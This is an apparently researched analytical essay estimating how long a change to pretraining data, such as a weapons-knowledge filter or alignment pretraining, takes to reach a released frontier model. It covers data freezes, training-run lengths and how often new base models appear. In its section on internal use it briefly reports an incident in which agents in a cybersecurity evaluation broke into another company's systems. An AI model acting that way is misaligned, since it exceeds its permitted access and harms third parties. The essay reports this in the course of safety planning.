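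The classifier takes longer, because somebody first has to decide what counts as dangerous. O'Brien and colleagues trained theirs on 198,184 documents, including biology texts that experts had labelled. Chen's team had no labels. One of their six methods was a list of names that rarely appear in innocent text. Another used a "canary" model trained on harmful documents. If the canary predicted a document much better than an ordinary model did, the document was probably about weapons. Chen and colleagues also read samples of what their classifiers had flagged to check whether it was the material they meant to remove. To filter out a new subject, such as how to break into computer networks, a team would have to do most of this again.

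A production corpus is also messier than a research corpus. According to OpenAI's disclosure for Astra, the training data covers many languages and includes more than a billion images, as well as audio and video, partly as transcripts and captions. A list of English key terms won't catch a protocol in Russian or a labelled diagram of laboratory equipment. OpenAI may have solved this for its routine filters, but someone has to check that the solution works for a new subject.

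The developer then does trial runs. Each threshold for the classifier's score produces a different corpus, and the experience of Chen and colleagues suggests that a developer can't choose reliably between two corpora without training a model on each. A thousand chips would finish a small run in less than a day, at the 20,000 chip-hours per model that Tice and colleagues report. But the larger gpt-oss model took about a hundred times as many chip-hours, and a frontier model takes even more, so at some point the developer has to stop testing and trust that the results from small models will hold for the large one.

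OpenAI wrote that it used midtraining in its March trial because changes there are "easier to derisk" than changes to pretraining, and "therefore more likely to be adopted". This is the most direct statement from a developer about what delays these measures. A developer can fix a mistake in midtraining by repeating a short stage. But a filter that damages the model's ability in chemistry spoils the most expensive thing the developer makes if the damage shows only after pretraining.

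Some damage to the model's knowledge of chemistry and biology is hard to avoid. Chen and colleagues found that these subjects are affected most when the filter is too aggressive, and no experiment can determine how much biology a company should give up for a given reduction in risk. The people who worry about weapons and the people who sell the model to pharmaceutical companies have to agree on that. OpenAI halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss instead of dropping them, which looks like the result of such a negotiation, though the company doesn't describe one.

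Competition also gives developers a reason not to go first. OpenAI deliberately fine-tuned gpt-oss for harm and found that, on most biology evaluations, at least one existing open model came close to the fine-tuned version. If attackers can download a rival's model, a developer that filters its own training data removes some useful knowledge from its model and protects few people. This argument is reasonable for open models of average capability, but it is much weaker for a model that can do what no open model can, and the danger would be greatest with such a model.

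The last obstacle is getting the change accepted into the training run. Many teams want to change the corpus because all of the company's next-generation products may depend on it, and each late change casts doubt on trials that others have already done. A change that raises scores on coding tests easily finds support, but the best a filter's supporters can hope for on ordinary benchmarks is that scores stay the same, so they have to argue for it on other grounds. This is an inference from how training works, not a documented cause, because developers say almost nothing in public about how they choose between competing changes.

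Any estimate of A from this evidence is a guess. A might be a few weeks for a filter that already exists and has been through one production run. For a new measure, three to nine months seems plausible. A first trial would take two or three of those months, judging by how quickly OpenAI tried the documents from Tice and colleagues, and the rest would go to building a production version and getting people to agree. These estimates apply only to developers that are persuaded, since the others won't adopt the measure.

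### What could speed adoption

Developers can adopt a change faster when researchers publish their materials. OpenAI could run its trial within two months partly because Tice and colleagues had released their documents, so it didn't have to write its own. O'Brien and colleagues have released their code and models too. Developers could go further and share labelled examples or trained classifiers with one another, although a good detector of dangerous documents would also help someone looking for them.

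A developer can also do the slow work in advance. If a weapons filter is part of the standard pipeline, as it apparently was when OpenAI prepared gpt-oss, each new corpus goes through it by default and nobody has to argue for filtering again. The team can then improve the filter between data freezes and use the old version if the new one isn't ready.

EU disclosure law puts limited pressure on developers to filter dangerous knowledge from pretraining data. On the EU's disclosure form, developers describe how they remove content that is illegal under European law, and OpenAI lists keyword rules, classifiers and matching against known files. A paper on how a virus spreads between mammals is usually legal, so this question usually doesn't cover it. A company could describe a filter for dangerous knowledge in the optional field for other information about data processing, but OpenAI entered "N/A"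 there for Astra.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closer, since its safety chapter mentions filtering training data. The Code is voluntary, and OpenAI says in the same disclosure that it has signed, though the question on the form is about the Code's copyright commitments. The safety chapter appears to offer data filtering as one example of a suitable mitigation, so signatories could choose others. If so, safety staff could cite the Code when arguing internally for filtering, but it wouldn't require a company to filter anything.

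Anthropic's own policy works in a similar way. As Chen and colleagues described it in 2025, the Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to mitigating the risk from these weapons and to limiting the spread of harmful information by its models. Because this commitment is about outcomes, Anthropic could meet it with a classifier on the finished product. Rules of this kind are sensible because regulators don't know which safeguard works best, but a company with a release date will prefer whichever one it can have ready by then. A requirement to disclose would be a small burden on developers by comparison. Each model card could state which dangerous subjects the developer filtered out of pretraining, what method it used, and what share of documents it removed.

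## Once the change is decided, how long until a model that carries it is released?

The lead time of a change to the pretraining data is the sum of four intervals, in months:

$$L = a + w + t + q$$

$a$ is the time spent on preparation, $w$ is the wait for the next data freeze, $t$ is the length of pretraining, and $q$ is the time from the end of pretraining to release, including midtraining, post-training and safety testing. The formula assumes that pretraining starts on the day of the freeze. If a developer spends a few weeks on final checks first, $L$ grows by those weeks.

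The only estimate for $a$ is the rough guess already given of three to nine months for a new measure, or a few weeks for an existing filter. A developer that decides only after its first trial has less preparation left to do.

A developer does much other work in the same period. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only about a tenth of it went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for work such as trial runs, synthetic data and basic research. A few more trials to test a filter would add very little to such a budget.

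### Waiting for the next freeze

If freezes come every C months and the developer finishes preparing at a random point in the cycle, $w$ averages C/2. The earlier estimate, R + T/2, uses the same average, with T for C and R for t + q.

Real freezes are unlikely to be so regular. Irregular ones make the average wait longer, because a change is more likely to become ready during a long gap than during a short one. For gaps of varying length G, the average wait is

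$$\bar{w} = \frac{E[G^2]}{2\,E[G]}$$

where E stands for the average. If the gaps alternate between three and nine months, the average gap is still six months, but the average wait rises from 3 months to 3.75.

A safety team inside the company can time its change better than chance, because it can find out when the next freeze is due and work backwards from that date. Outside researchers mostly can't, because developers don't announce their freezes.

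### How long pretraining takes

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing behind AI, has collected the training times of many well-known models. The six that used the most computation are all language models, and each took between 89 and 104 days to train, or about three months. GPT-4 took 95 days. Grok 3, which xAI released almost two years later, used about seventeen times as much computation but took 90 days. For these models, nearly all the growth in computation since GPT-4 seems to have come from more or faster chips rather than longer training.

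Epoch's list has no frontier model from 2026. For GPT-6 Astra, Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI used more than 100,000 GPUs at its site in Texas for its largest training run so far, but the company's figures didn't include a duration. Thompson's *GPT 6* (2026) dates Astra's pretraining to roughly January to July 2026, which would be about six months, but gives no source.

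An end date as late as July seems unlikely, because by 1 August OpenAI was crediting an internal version of Astra with new results in mathematics. The model would have needed a lot of reinforcement learning before that.

Outside analysts who estimate how large future training runs could be often assume that a run lasts about four months. That seems reasonable for planning, since it is a little longer than the documented runs and allows for some growth.

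There is also an economic argument that runs can't get much longer. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, imagine a developer that wants a finished model by a date D and has to choose when to start. Chips improve at a yearly rate g, so chips bought at time s deliver computation per dollar at a rate of $H_0 e^{gs}$. By the deadline, each dollar has paid for

$$F(s) = H_0 e^{gs}(D - s)$$

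Starting a training run later means better chips but less time to use them. Setting the derivative with respect to the start time $s$ to zero gives $D - s = 1/g$, so the best run lasts $1/g$ years.

With progress in hardware alone, Sevilla and colleagues get 3.6 years. But algorithms improve too, and a developer more or less has to settle on its algorithms when training begins, so their rate of improvement adds to g. In a later update, Epoch AI assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year and that hardware delivers 1.35 times as much computation per dollar. The best length is then

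$$\frac{12}{\ln 3 + \ln 1.35} \approx 8.6 \text{ months}$$

with an uncertainty range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. A developer that trained for longer would lose to a rival that started later with better methods.

This is an upper limit, and the largest documented training runs are much shorter. Epoch also finds that frontier training times have grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. At that rate, they would reach the limit around May 2027. But GPT-3 took only 15 days to train in 2020, and the largest runs have stayed at about three months since GPT-4, so the trend may not predict the next few years well.

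### From finished pretraining to release

In late March 2026, The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally* relayed a report by The Information that OpenAI had finished pretraining a model code-named Spud. Altman expected to have a very strong model in "a few weeks". Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Kantrowitz in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that Spud was "a new base", so it was a new pretraining generation, not an update of an older model. OpenAI released it as GPT-5.5 on 23 April, about a month after the report. Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) confirms that Spud and GPT-5.5 are the same model.

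The true interval was probably longer. The report shows only that pretraining was over by late March, and it may have ended weeks earlier. According to Axios, some Nvidia employees tested GPT-5.5 for several weeks before the rest of the company got access, so a usable version probably existed by early April. It is very unlikely that OpenAI did all the reinforcement learning in the few days between the report and those tests.

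Meta's case is a little clearer. By early February 2026, The Decoder's *Meta's internal memo signals AI comeback after rocky year* had relayed another report by The Information, based on an internal memo, that Meta had finished pretraining a model code-named Avocado but had not begun post-training. Meta released the model as Muse Spark on 8 April (Axios, *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang*, 2026). The time from the end of pretraining to release was therefore at least about two months, because the memo came after pretraining ended.

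Axios adds that Meta's team built Muse Spark in nine months. The work through the end of pretraining therefore took at most about seven months. A data change that the team adopted on its first day could have reached users in nine months, because a new team starting a new model has not yet frozen its training data.

GPT-4 took much longer, about seven months. By Thompson's timeline, it finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI released it on 14 March 2023. Two likely reasons the gap has since shrunk are that developers face more competition and that they update their models more often. A developer that plans to keep improving a model after launch can launch it sooner. Brockman, for example, told Kantrowitz that the first release of Spud would be "an early version of what we have coming".

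Two months for $q$ also fits some looser evidence. Epoch AI notes that weeks or months often pass between the end of training and a model's announcement. When Denain and Wu match a company's computing costs to its models, they assume the models come out one quarter after the spending.

Safety problems can still lengthen the interval. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company then delayed parts of the model's development and release to strengthen its safeguards. OpenAI also paused some of Astra's training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, in which agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into another company's systems. If $q$ is normally two months, a two-week pause makes it about a quarter longer.

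### Internal use before release

A developer's own staff use a model before the public does. Anthropic made an early version of Claude Mythos Preview available inside the company on 24 February 2026, after an alignment review. It dated the public system card 7 April, six weeks later. Axios reported that only a handful of technology companies got access at first.

Some risks begin during this internal use, or earlier. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. The Hugging Face incident happened during an evaluation, so a safeguard that applied only to customers would not have prevented it.

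The relevant date therefore depends on the safety measure. A filter for weapons biology mainly guards against misuse by outside users, so the release date is the relevant one. Alignment pretraining is meant to influence how a model behaves towards everyone, including its developer, so its benefits would begin with the first internal use. If internal use typically starts six weeks before release, those benefits would begin six weeks sooner than L suggests. But the danger from a misaligned model inside the company also begins before release, so the developer has no extra time to prepare.

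### A worked example

Take a developer that decides on a new filter in early December 2026. Suppose that preparation takes six months, freezes come every six months, pretraining takes four months, and the model comes out two months after that. The average lead time is

$$L = 6 + \frac{6}{2} + 4 + 2 = 15 \text{ months}$$

The filter is ready in early June 2027. On average, the next freeze comes in early September, pretraining ends in early January 2028, and users get the model in early March 2028. The release comes as early as December 2027 if the filter is ready just before a freeze, and as late as June 2028 if the developer just misses one.

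The table gives the basis for each input and the average lead time if that input alone is halved or doubled.

| Input | Value | Basis | L if halved | L if doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation, a | 6 months | Assumption: middle of a rough range | 12 months | 21 months |
| Time between freezes, C | 6 months | Assumption: developers don't publish their schedules | 13.5 months | 18 months |
| Pretraining, t | 4 months | Evidence from runs up to 2025, plus an allowance for growth | 13 months | 19 months |
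| Post-training, testing and release, q | 2 months | Evidence from Muse Spark and GPT-5.5, both minimum intervals | 14 months | 17 months |

Preparation is the largest term in the sum and has the weakest evidence. C has the same value, but it adds only half as much to the average lead time because a developer waits half a cycle on average. If the developer already had a working filter and needed no preparation, the average lead time would fall to nine months, and the model would come out in September 2027.

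Eight months of pretraining is one of the less likely changes. It would be close to Epoch's ceiling and hard to combine with a freeze every six months, because the developer would have to start each run before the last one had finished. If C rose to eight months as well, the average lead time would be 20 months. A return to GPT-4's seven months between training and release would have the same effect, and the model would come out in August 2028.

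Several inputs could also be wrong in the same direction. If an existing filter needs two weeks of work, the training run takes three months and release follows one month later, the average time from decision to release is 7.5 months. A change decided in December 2026 would then reach users in July 2027. If preparation takes nine months, there is one freeze a year, the run takes six months and release follows seven months later, the average is 28 months, and the change would reach users in April 2029.

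## How often do frontier developers train a new base model?

A data freeze every six months is an assumption, because developers announce products, not training runs. OpenAI released eight flagship versions from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about one every two months. Only two of them, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, almost certainly had new base models. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.6 may have had them too, and the other four probably came from further training of an existing base model. If all eight had come from new base models, a safety team that missed one data freeze could have caught the next within weeks.

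Estimating C, the average number of months between new base models, therefore requires indirect evidence. OpenAI's own measurements of its base models are the best starting point.

### OpenAI's log-perplexity figures

In November 2026 OpenAI published the log-perplexity of its base models since GPT-3.5, measured on its own code that it had kept out of training. The figure was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for recent models. The model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics scored about 0.76. A drop from 0.91 to 0.76 raises the probability that a model gives the correct next token from about 40 percent to about 47 percent (as a geometric average).

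METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, analysed the figures two days later. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) plots the log-perplexity of 13 models against their release dates and fits two straight lines. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. The steeper line covers only nine months and a handful of models.

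Log-perplexity fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 alone. That is more than the total fall implied by the trend line, which drops 0.022 a year, or about 0.07 from late 2022 to February 2026. So after GPT-4, OpenAI's base models barely improved on this measure for almost three years, apart from GPT-4.5, which was unusually large. GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, scored close to GPT-4.

We would expect a flat line if OpenAI kept building new products on old base models and got most of its progress from reinforcement learning. But a flat line doesn't prove that OpenAI trained no new base models. A company can also train a new base model to get the same quality at a lower running cost, as OpenAI probably did with GPT-4o.

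The bend in 2026 has several possible explanations, with different implications for C. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved its problems. It could then apply two years of accumulated research at once, with far more computing power than it had used for earlier base models. Greg Brockman similarly described Spud, the base model of GPT-5.5, as the combined result of two years of research. By gw's estimate, five to six months separate Spud from GPT-6.2 Astra, enough time for another full training run of three or four months.

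AI systems may also have sped up the research. OpenAI says AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of its most recent models, but it attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only a smaller part to automation. The timing of GPT-5.5 supports this. OpenAI had finished pretraining it by late March 2026, so with a three-month run it must have settled most of the design around the end of 2025, and any help from AI came from the weaker systems of that year.

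If a backlog of research caused the bend, new base models should become less frequent once OpenAI has used up that backlog. If AI assistance caused the bend, each base model will go out of date sooner, and C may keep falling.

Some of the bend could also be an artefact of measurement. Log-perplexity is an average per token, and GPT-4o introduced a new tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. Suppose a file has 1,000 tokens under the old tokenizer and a model averages 0.90 on it, for a total error of 900. If the new tokenizer splits the same file into 950 tokens, an equally good model averages 900/950, or 0.95, and looks worse. Dividing the total error by the size of the file removes the problem:

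$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{N\,\ell}{B \ln 2}$$

where $\ell$ is the log-perplexity, N the number of tokens and B the number of bytes. If OpenAI didn't correct for the change, its chart understates the progress from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. That would make the years before 2026 look too flat, but it couldn't produce the steep fall since then unless OpenAI had changed its tokenizer again.

The choice of test text could matter more. Raschka notes that some of the gains in pretraining may come from working out how much code to put in the training mix. A developer that adds code will probably get better scores on held-out code even if the model predicts other text no better. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training computation on the horizontal axis, which would help separate the effect of larger runs from that of better methods.

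### How many of the 13 models came from separate runs?

Two products with exactly the same base model must get the same log-perplexity on the same text, but products with different base models can also get similar scores. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5, for example, have similar scores, but they came out 14 months apart and almost certainly have different base models.

A different score doesn't prove there was a new pretraining run either, because midtraining also changes the weights. On OpenAI's chart, the improvement appears to begin with GPT-5.3, but GPT-5.3-Codex had the same price and published knowledge cutoff (the date of its most recent training data) as GPT-5.2. OpenAI may have trained the GPT-5.2 base model further on code, which would lower its log-perplexity on a test made of code.

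Developers can also release a model from a pretraining run that hasn't finished. Once a partly trained base model is better than the old one, developers have a commercial reason to post-train a copy and sell it while pretraining continues. Two products could then have different scores even though both came from the same run and the same data freeze.

The chart alone therefore doesn't show how many of the 13 came from separate runs. It is fairly safe to count GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-5.2, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6.2 Astra are possible additions. A reasonable estimate is six to nine.

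### Finding where a model's knowledge stops

Outsiders can estimate when a model's training data ended by testing it on dated events, because it has no information about later events unless it looks them up. One independent tester made a quiz from Wikipedia's lists of daily events, with eight possible answers to each question, and gave it to models from several developers. A model scores well above the 12.5 percent expected from guessing on events that its training data covered well, and its score drops towards 12.5 percent for events after the data ended.

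The drop is usually gradual because people keep writing about an event for months or years. A corpus from December contains far more about the previous January than about November, so the quiz tends to give a date somewhat before the last document. The quiz is also unreliable for weak models. A small model in the GPT-5.6 family appeared to have training data from the future, but only because it made so many mistakes at every date that there was no clear drop.

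This method puts the knowledge cutoff of Claude Opus 4.7 and the later Anthropic models tested at around the end of December 2025. The tester concluded that they came from the same training run. The GPT-5.6 models have a cutoff around the end of February 2026, later than GPT-5.5's, which suggests that GPT-5.6 had its own base model.

The conclusion about Anthropic goes a little too far, because the group includes Opus, Sonnet and Fable models, which presumably differ in size, and models of different sizes can't have the same weights. Anthropic may have trained several base models on one corpus, or trained the smaller models on the outputs of the largest. The difference matters little to a safety team, since a filter that wasn't ready before the corpus was frozen would have been too late for every base model trained on it.

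A cutoff two or three months later than GPT-5.5's could mean that GPT-5.6 had a new pretraining run, or only midtraining on recent documents. When GPT-5.5 came out, some forum analysts expected GPT-5.6 to be the same base model with more reinforcement learning. The quiz results are evidence against that prediction but don't rule it out.

Anthropic gives Opus 5's knowledge cutoff as May 2026, but the model did no better on the quiz than models with a January cutoff. The tester got the same result with other kinds of questions, including ones about versions of software packages. The most likely explanation is that the published date includes later training stages, which added a little recent material but not much knowledge of recent events. Anyone who took the published date as the date of the data freeze would be wrong by four or five months, and would count a new pretraining generation where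 there probably wasn't one.

These results put only a weak limit on C at Anthropic. Opus 5 came out in July 2026. If release comes five or six months after the data freeze, its corpus must have been ready by January or February. Anthropic could have frozen another corpus in March without affecting the quiz results.

Internal models make counting harder still. A METR report on Anthropic contains a graph of the company's models, including unreleased ones under labels such as "Model 2". dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, another LessWrong thread, points out that two of the unreleased models have the same dates as public ones, and takes the models in each pair to be different checkpoints of the same pretrained model. The paired models differ in capability by only about three weeks of progress on the graph's trend, which fits this reading, but it is still a guess based on the positions of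 points on a graph.

### Counting OpenAI's base models

A jump in OpenAI's prices may also indicate a new and larger base model, since larger models cost more to run, and a jump in the published cutoff may indicate a new corpus. The last column gives the most common interpretation among forum analysts. OpenAI has confirmed only the entry for GPT-5.5.

| Version | Price per million input tokens | Published knowledge cutoff | Likely base model |
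|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | $1.25 | September 2024 | Same as GPT-4o |
| GPT-5.2 | $1.75 | August 2025 | Probably new |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | $1.75 | August 2025 | Probably the same as GPT-5.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | $2.50 | August 2025 | Probably the same as GPT-5.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | $5.00 | December 2025 | New |

A quiz on the dates of people's deaths supports the first row. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 all show a dip in accuracy for deaths in late 2023, and GPT-5.2 doesn't. If the first four models share a base model, OpenAI built a year and a half of flagship products on a corpus it had frozen by early 2024. A safety filter finished just after that freeze would have been absent from all four.

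It is less clear whether GPT-5.2 has a new base model. OpenAI declares in its European disclosure that GPT-5.2 is not a modification of a prior model, but some forum users, citing leaks, said that GPT-5.5 was the first really new base model after a long gap. In December 2025, for example, The Information reported from a leak that OpenAI had solved key problems in pretraining with a model code-named Garlic. Forum users disagree about which released model, if any, was Garlic.

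SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, has claimed that OpenAI completed no successful full-scale pretraining run for a new, widely deployed frontier model after GPT-4o in May 2024. gw treats the failure as common knowledge and cites SemiAnalysis. The claim comes from outside OpenAI, but it fits the flat stretch in the log-perplexity figures. It also depends on what counts as "successful" and "widely deployed", because OpenAI trained and released GPT-4.5 in that period, then built little on it.

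OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, almost 42 months later. If it released n new base models after GPT-4 in that time, the average interval is

$$C = \frac{42}{n}$$

A strict count includes four new base models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, GPT-5.5 and Astra) and gives an interval of 10.5 months between them. Adding GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.6 shortens the interval to seven months. Removing GPT-4.5 from the strict count, on the grounds that a safety change in it would have reached few users for long, lengthens the interval to 14 months.

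In November, *AI #197*, an issue of a weekly AI newsletter, called GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model. If it has its own base model, the average under the generous count falls further, to a little over six months. But it would have followed GPT-6 Astra so closely that the two training runs must have overlapped or one must have been short.

The average also hides how uneven the pace has been. On the strict count, the gaps were about 14, 9.5, 14 and 4.5 months. Taking these as a stand-in for the gaps between freezes, and using the formula for irregular gaps, a change that became ready at a random time would have waited

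$$\bar{w} = \frac{14^2 + 9.5^2 + 14^2 + 4.5^2}{2 \times 42} \approx 6.0 \text{ months}$$

for the next freeze, compared with 5.25 months if the freezes had been evenly spaced. The two 14-month gaps account for more than three quarters of the expected wait.

### The other developers

There is less evidence for other companies, except where they publish their weights. The intervals in the table are estimates, and the confidence levels apply to these intervals, not to the individual facts.

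| Developer | Main evidence | Estimated interval | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Log-perplexity, quizzes, disclosures and leaks | 7 to 10.5 months since GPT-4, perhaps 4 to 5 in 2026 | Medium |
| Anthropic | Quizzes and guesses about internal models | 6 to 12 months | Low |
| Google | Gaps between main version numbers | 8 to 12 months | Low |
| Meta | Llama 3, Llama 4 and Muse Spark, released a year apart | About 12 months | Medium |
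| xAI | Grok 3 and Grok 4, which may share a base model | 6 to 18 months | Low |
| DeepSeek | Published weights and technical papers | About 16 months between V3 and V4 | Medium to high |

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, is the easiest to check. It released the V3 base model in December 2024 and said it had built later models on it, including the reasoning model R1. Its next generation trained from scratch, V4, followed in the spring of 2026. Someone counting names would have thought DeepSeek produced a new model every few months.

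Meta released all three models in April of successive years, so its interval looks regular. But Meta set up a new team and a new line of models after Llama 4, so the old schedule may be a poor guide to the next one.

The estimate for Google is the weakest. Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 came out eight months apart in 2025, and there were rumours that Gemini 3 used a new pretraining method. The true interval between new base models is shorter if Google also trains them for some of its smaller releases, and longer if one of the main versions was an update of an older base model.

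xAI's Grok 4 followed Grok 3 by only five months. According to a 2025 comment in *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a LessWrong discussion, the computation spent on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 had almost caught up with the amount spent on pretraining. A company that spends so much on the later stage can release a much better model without a new base.

### What limits the pace

A developer can't train base models one after another without pause, because it needs the same machines for other work. If pretraining takes t months and the largest cluster is free for it a fraction f of the time, then with one run at a time

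$$C \ge \frac{t}{f}$$

If a run takes four months and the cluster is free half the time, C is at least eight months. The value of f is unknown. A developer with several large data centres can avoid this limit by running two jobs in parallel, but each job then gets only part of the company's computing power.

Developers tend to train new base models when new hardware arrives, partly because a model has to fit into the memory of the machines that serve it to users. The eight-chip servers common when OpenAI released GPT-4o held 640 gigabytes. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights needs 1,000 gigabytes, so it would have to be split across servers, which is slower and more expensive. The next generation of servers held about 1,400 gigabytes. Until enough of those were running, OpenAI had little reason to train a much larger base model for a mass product. By one forum estimate,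 Google and Anthropic could serve models with several trillion weights by late 2025, while OpenAI had to wait for machines that arrived in 2026.

New data centres also give developers a reason to train a new base model, one that uses the added capacity. According to the comment in *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, the growth in training computation would continue until 2026, when the first one-gigawatt sites for a single AI company would be complete, including OpenAI's in Abilene, Texas. That may be part of the reason for OpenAI's burst in 2026. If later sites take longer to build, the next burst may not come for some time. Other forum analysts expect pretraining computation to keep growing steadily through 2028.

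Cheaper pretraining pulls towards a shorter interval. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took one published training recipe and one public corpus from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained small models on combinations of them. Because the corpora differed, they compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead of on log-perplexity. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44 times, or

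$$44^{1/6} \approx 1.9$$

times a year. The computation needed for a given level of ability would then fall by almost half each year. Their models used less than a millionth of the computation of a frontier model, so the figure may not carry over.

The split between data and recipes matters more here than the total, because a developer can get the full benefit of a better corpus only by training a new base model on it. If most progress comes from data, each improvement to the corpus is a reason to start another run, and the developer can add a safety filter along with the changes it wants for commercial reasons.

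Reinforcement learning, by contrast, has given developers a reason to train new base models less often. One forum analyst guessed that in 2025 an extra unit of computation was about 30 times as productive in post-training as in pretraining. Even if that guess is wrong by a large factor, it helps explain why OpenAI stayed with GPT-4o's base model for so long. Reinforcement learning also lets developers spread improvements more evenly across releases. They can launch a new base model with just enough reinforcement learning to beat the old product, then add more in later versions while they pretrain the next base model.

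This shift may be nearly over. dprkay thinks reinforcement learning already takes so much of training computation that its share may be impossible to double again. Once that share stops growing, a developer that wants to keep improving its models at the same rate has to find gains elsewhere, most obviously in a better base model. Developers could also slow down deliberately, for instance if they accepted the common limits on log-perplexity that OpenAI has proposed.

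### A range for C

Six to 12 months is a defensible range for C at a leading developer, and nine months is a reasonable middle value. Six months is close to OpenAI's average on the loosest count. Twelve months fits Meta's record and is somewhat longer than OpenAI's average on the strict count. DeepSeek's 16 months falls outside this range, but it has had less computing power than the American companies.

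OpenAI's recent gap of four to five months between base models could last, but it would be a poor basis for planning. It is a single interval that followed a long delay, and sustaining that pace with four-month training runs would keep a large cluster busy with pretraining almost all the time. A gap well above 12 months would require a deliberate slowdown or another failure like the one OpenAI apparently had after GPT-4o.

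If the other inputs from the worked example are unchanged, lengthening the interval from six months to nine raises the average lead time from 15 months to 16.5, and lengthening it to 12 months raises the average to 18. A team that just misses a freeze has a lead time of 21 months with a nine-month interval and 24 months with a 12-month interval.

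## How many pretraining generations can still carry a change before 2030?

From 4 December 2026 to the start of 2030 is about 37 months, and a developer that adopts a change today can use only some of them. If preparation takes six months, the corpus is ready in early June 2027. If release comes six months after the data freeze, the last freeze that still matters is in early July 2029. That leaves 25 months. With a for preparation, R for the time from freeze to release and C for the interval between new base models, the average number of generations that can carry the change is

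$$N = \frac{37 - a - R}{C} = \frac{37 - 6 - 6}{C} = \frac{25}{C}$$

A developer that already has a working filter can skip the preparation and use 31 months.

| Months between new base models, C | Generations, with six months of preparation | Generations, with a filter ready today |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.3 | 7.8 |
| 6 | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| 9 | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| 12 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| 24 | 1.0 | 1.3 |

The fractions are averages over possible schedules. At one base model a year, a developer gets two usable freezes in eleven out of twelve schedules and three in the other.

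For a single leading developer, the most defensible interval is 6 to 12 months, so a new measure probably has two to four chances. Other developers will have their own schedules.

### Chances and lessons

If the first version of a change works, the number of chances has little effect on how soon a model with the change comes out. With a new base model every four months, there are six chances, and the first model to carry the change comes out after 14 months on average. With one new base model a year, there are two chances, and the average is 18 months, four months longer.

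The extra generations are useful mainly for correcting mistakes, and a developer can correct only what it has had time to notice. Suppose people need to use a model for three months before anyone understands its faults. The developer freezes the data in month 0, releases the model in month 6 and understands the fault in month 9. If C is six months, the next corpus was frozen in month 6 with the same fault in it. The correction goes into the freeze in month 12 and reaches users in month 18, in the generation after next. In general, a lesson that takes m months of use reaches the model k generations later, where

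$$k = \left\lceil \frac{R + m}{C} \right\rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. With R = 6 and m = 3, k is three for a developer that trains a base model every four months, two at six months and one at 12. (At nine months it is also one, but only if the developer can correct the corpus on the day it understands the fault.)

At intervals of four, six and 12 months, the correction therefore goes into a corpus frozen a year after the faulty one. Within the 25 months, a developer usually has time for a first version and one correction, and occasionally for a second correction. A developer with six chances can therefore learn from its results about as many times as a developer with two. The developer with six can use its extra models to try several versions of a filter before the first results come in, but if it uses the same version each time, any fault in the filter will affect three base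 models.

In all three cases, an error in the data therefore leaves the developer's newest model with a fault for a year, from month 6 to month 18, and nobody understands the fault for the first three months.

Some faults show up sooner. If a filter has removed too much ordinary chemistry, tests on the finished base model should reveal it about four months after the freeze, which leaves two months before the next freeze at C = 6. A model that behaves well in tests but badly in long agent tasks may take much longer to diagnose. Errors in alignment pretraining are therefore likely to last longer than errors in filtering.

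Small trial runs are valuable because they produce results in days. In the nine months it takes to learn from one frontier model, a thousand chips could train more than 300 models like those of Tice and colleagues. The trials can't reveal a fault that appears only at scale, but they can show that a classifier removes the wrong documents, as happened to Chen and colleagues, before the mistake affects a production corpus.

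Developers could also learn from one another. If one company published what its filter removed and what went wrong, a competitor freezing its data the following month could use the lesson without waiting for its own model to fail.

### Is 2030 the right end point?

Counting to 2030 assumes that a safety change to the data for a base model trained in 2029 would still be early enough to matter. It may be too late if AI systems take over much of AI research before then, because those systems would help shape later models, which could follow quickly. The most important base model might then be the one behind the first system that can do the research, and its pretraining data would be fixed months before anyone saw what that system could do.

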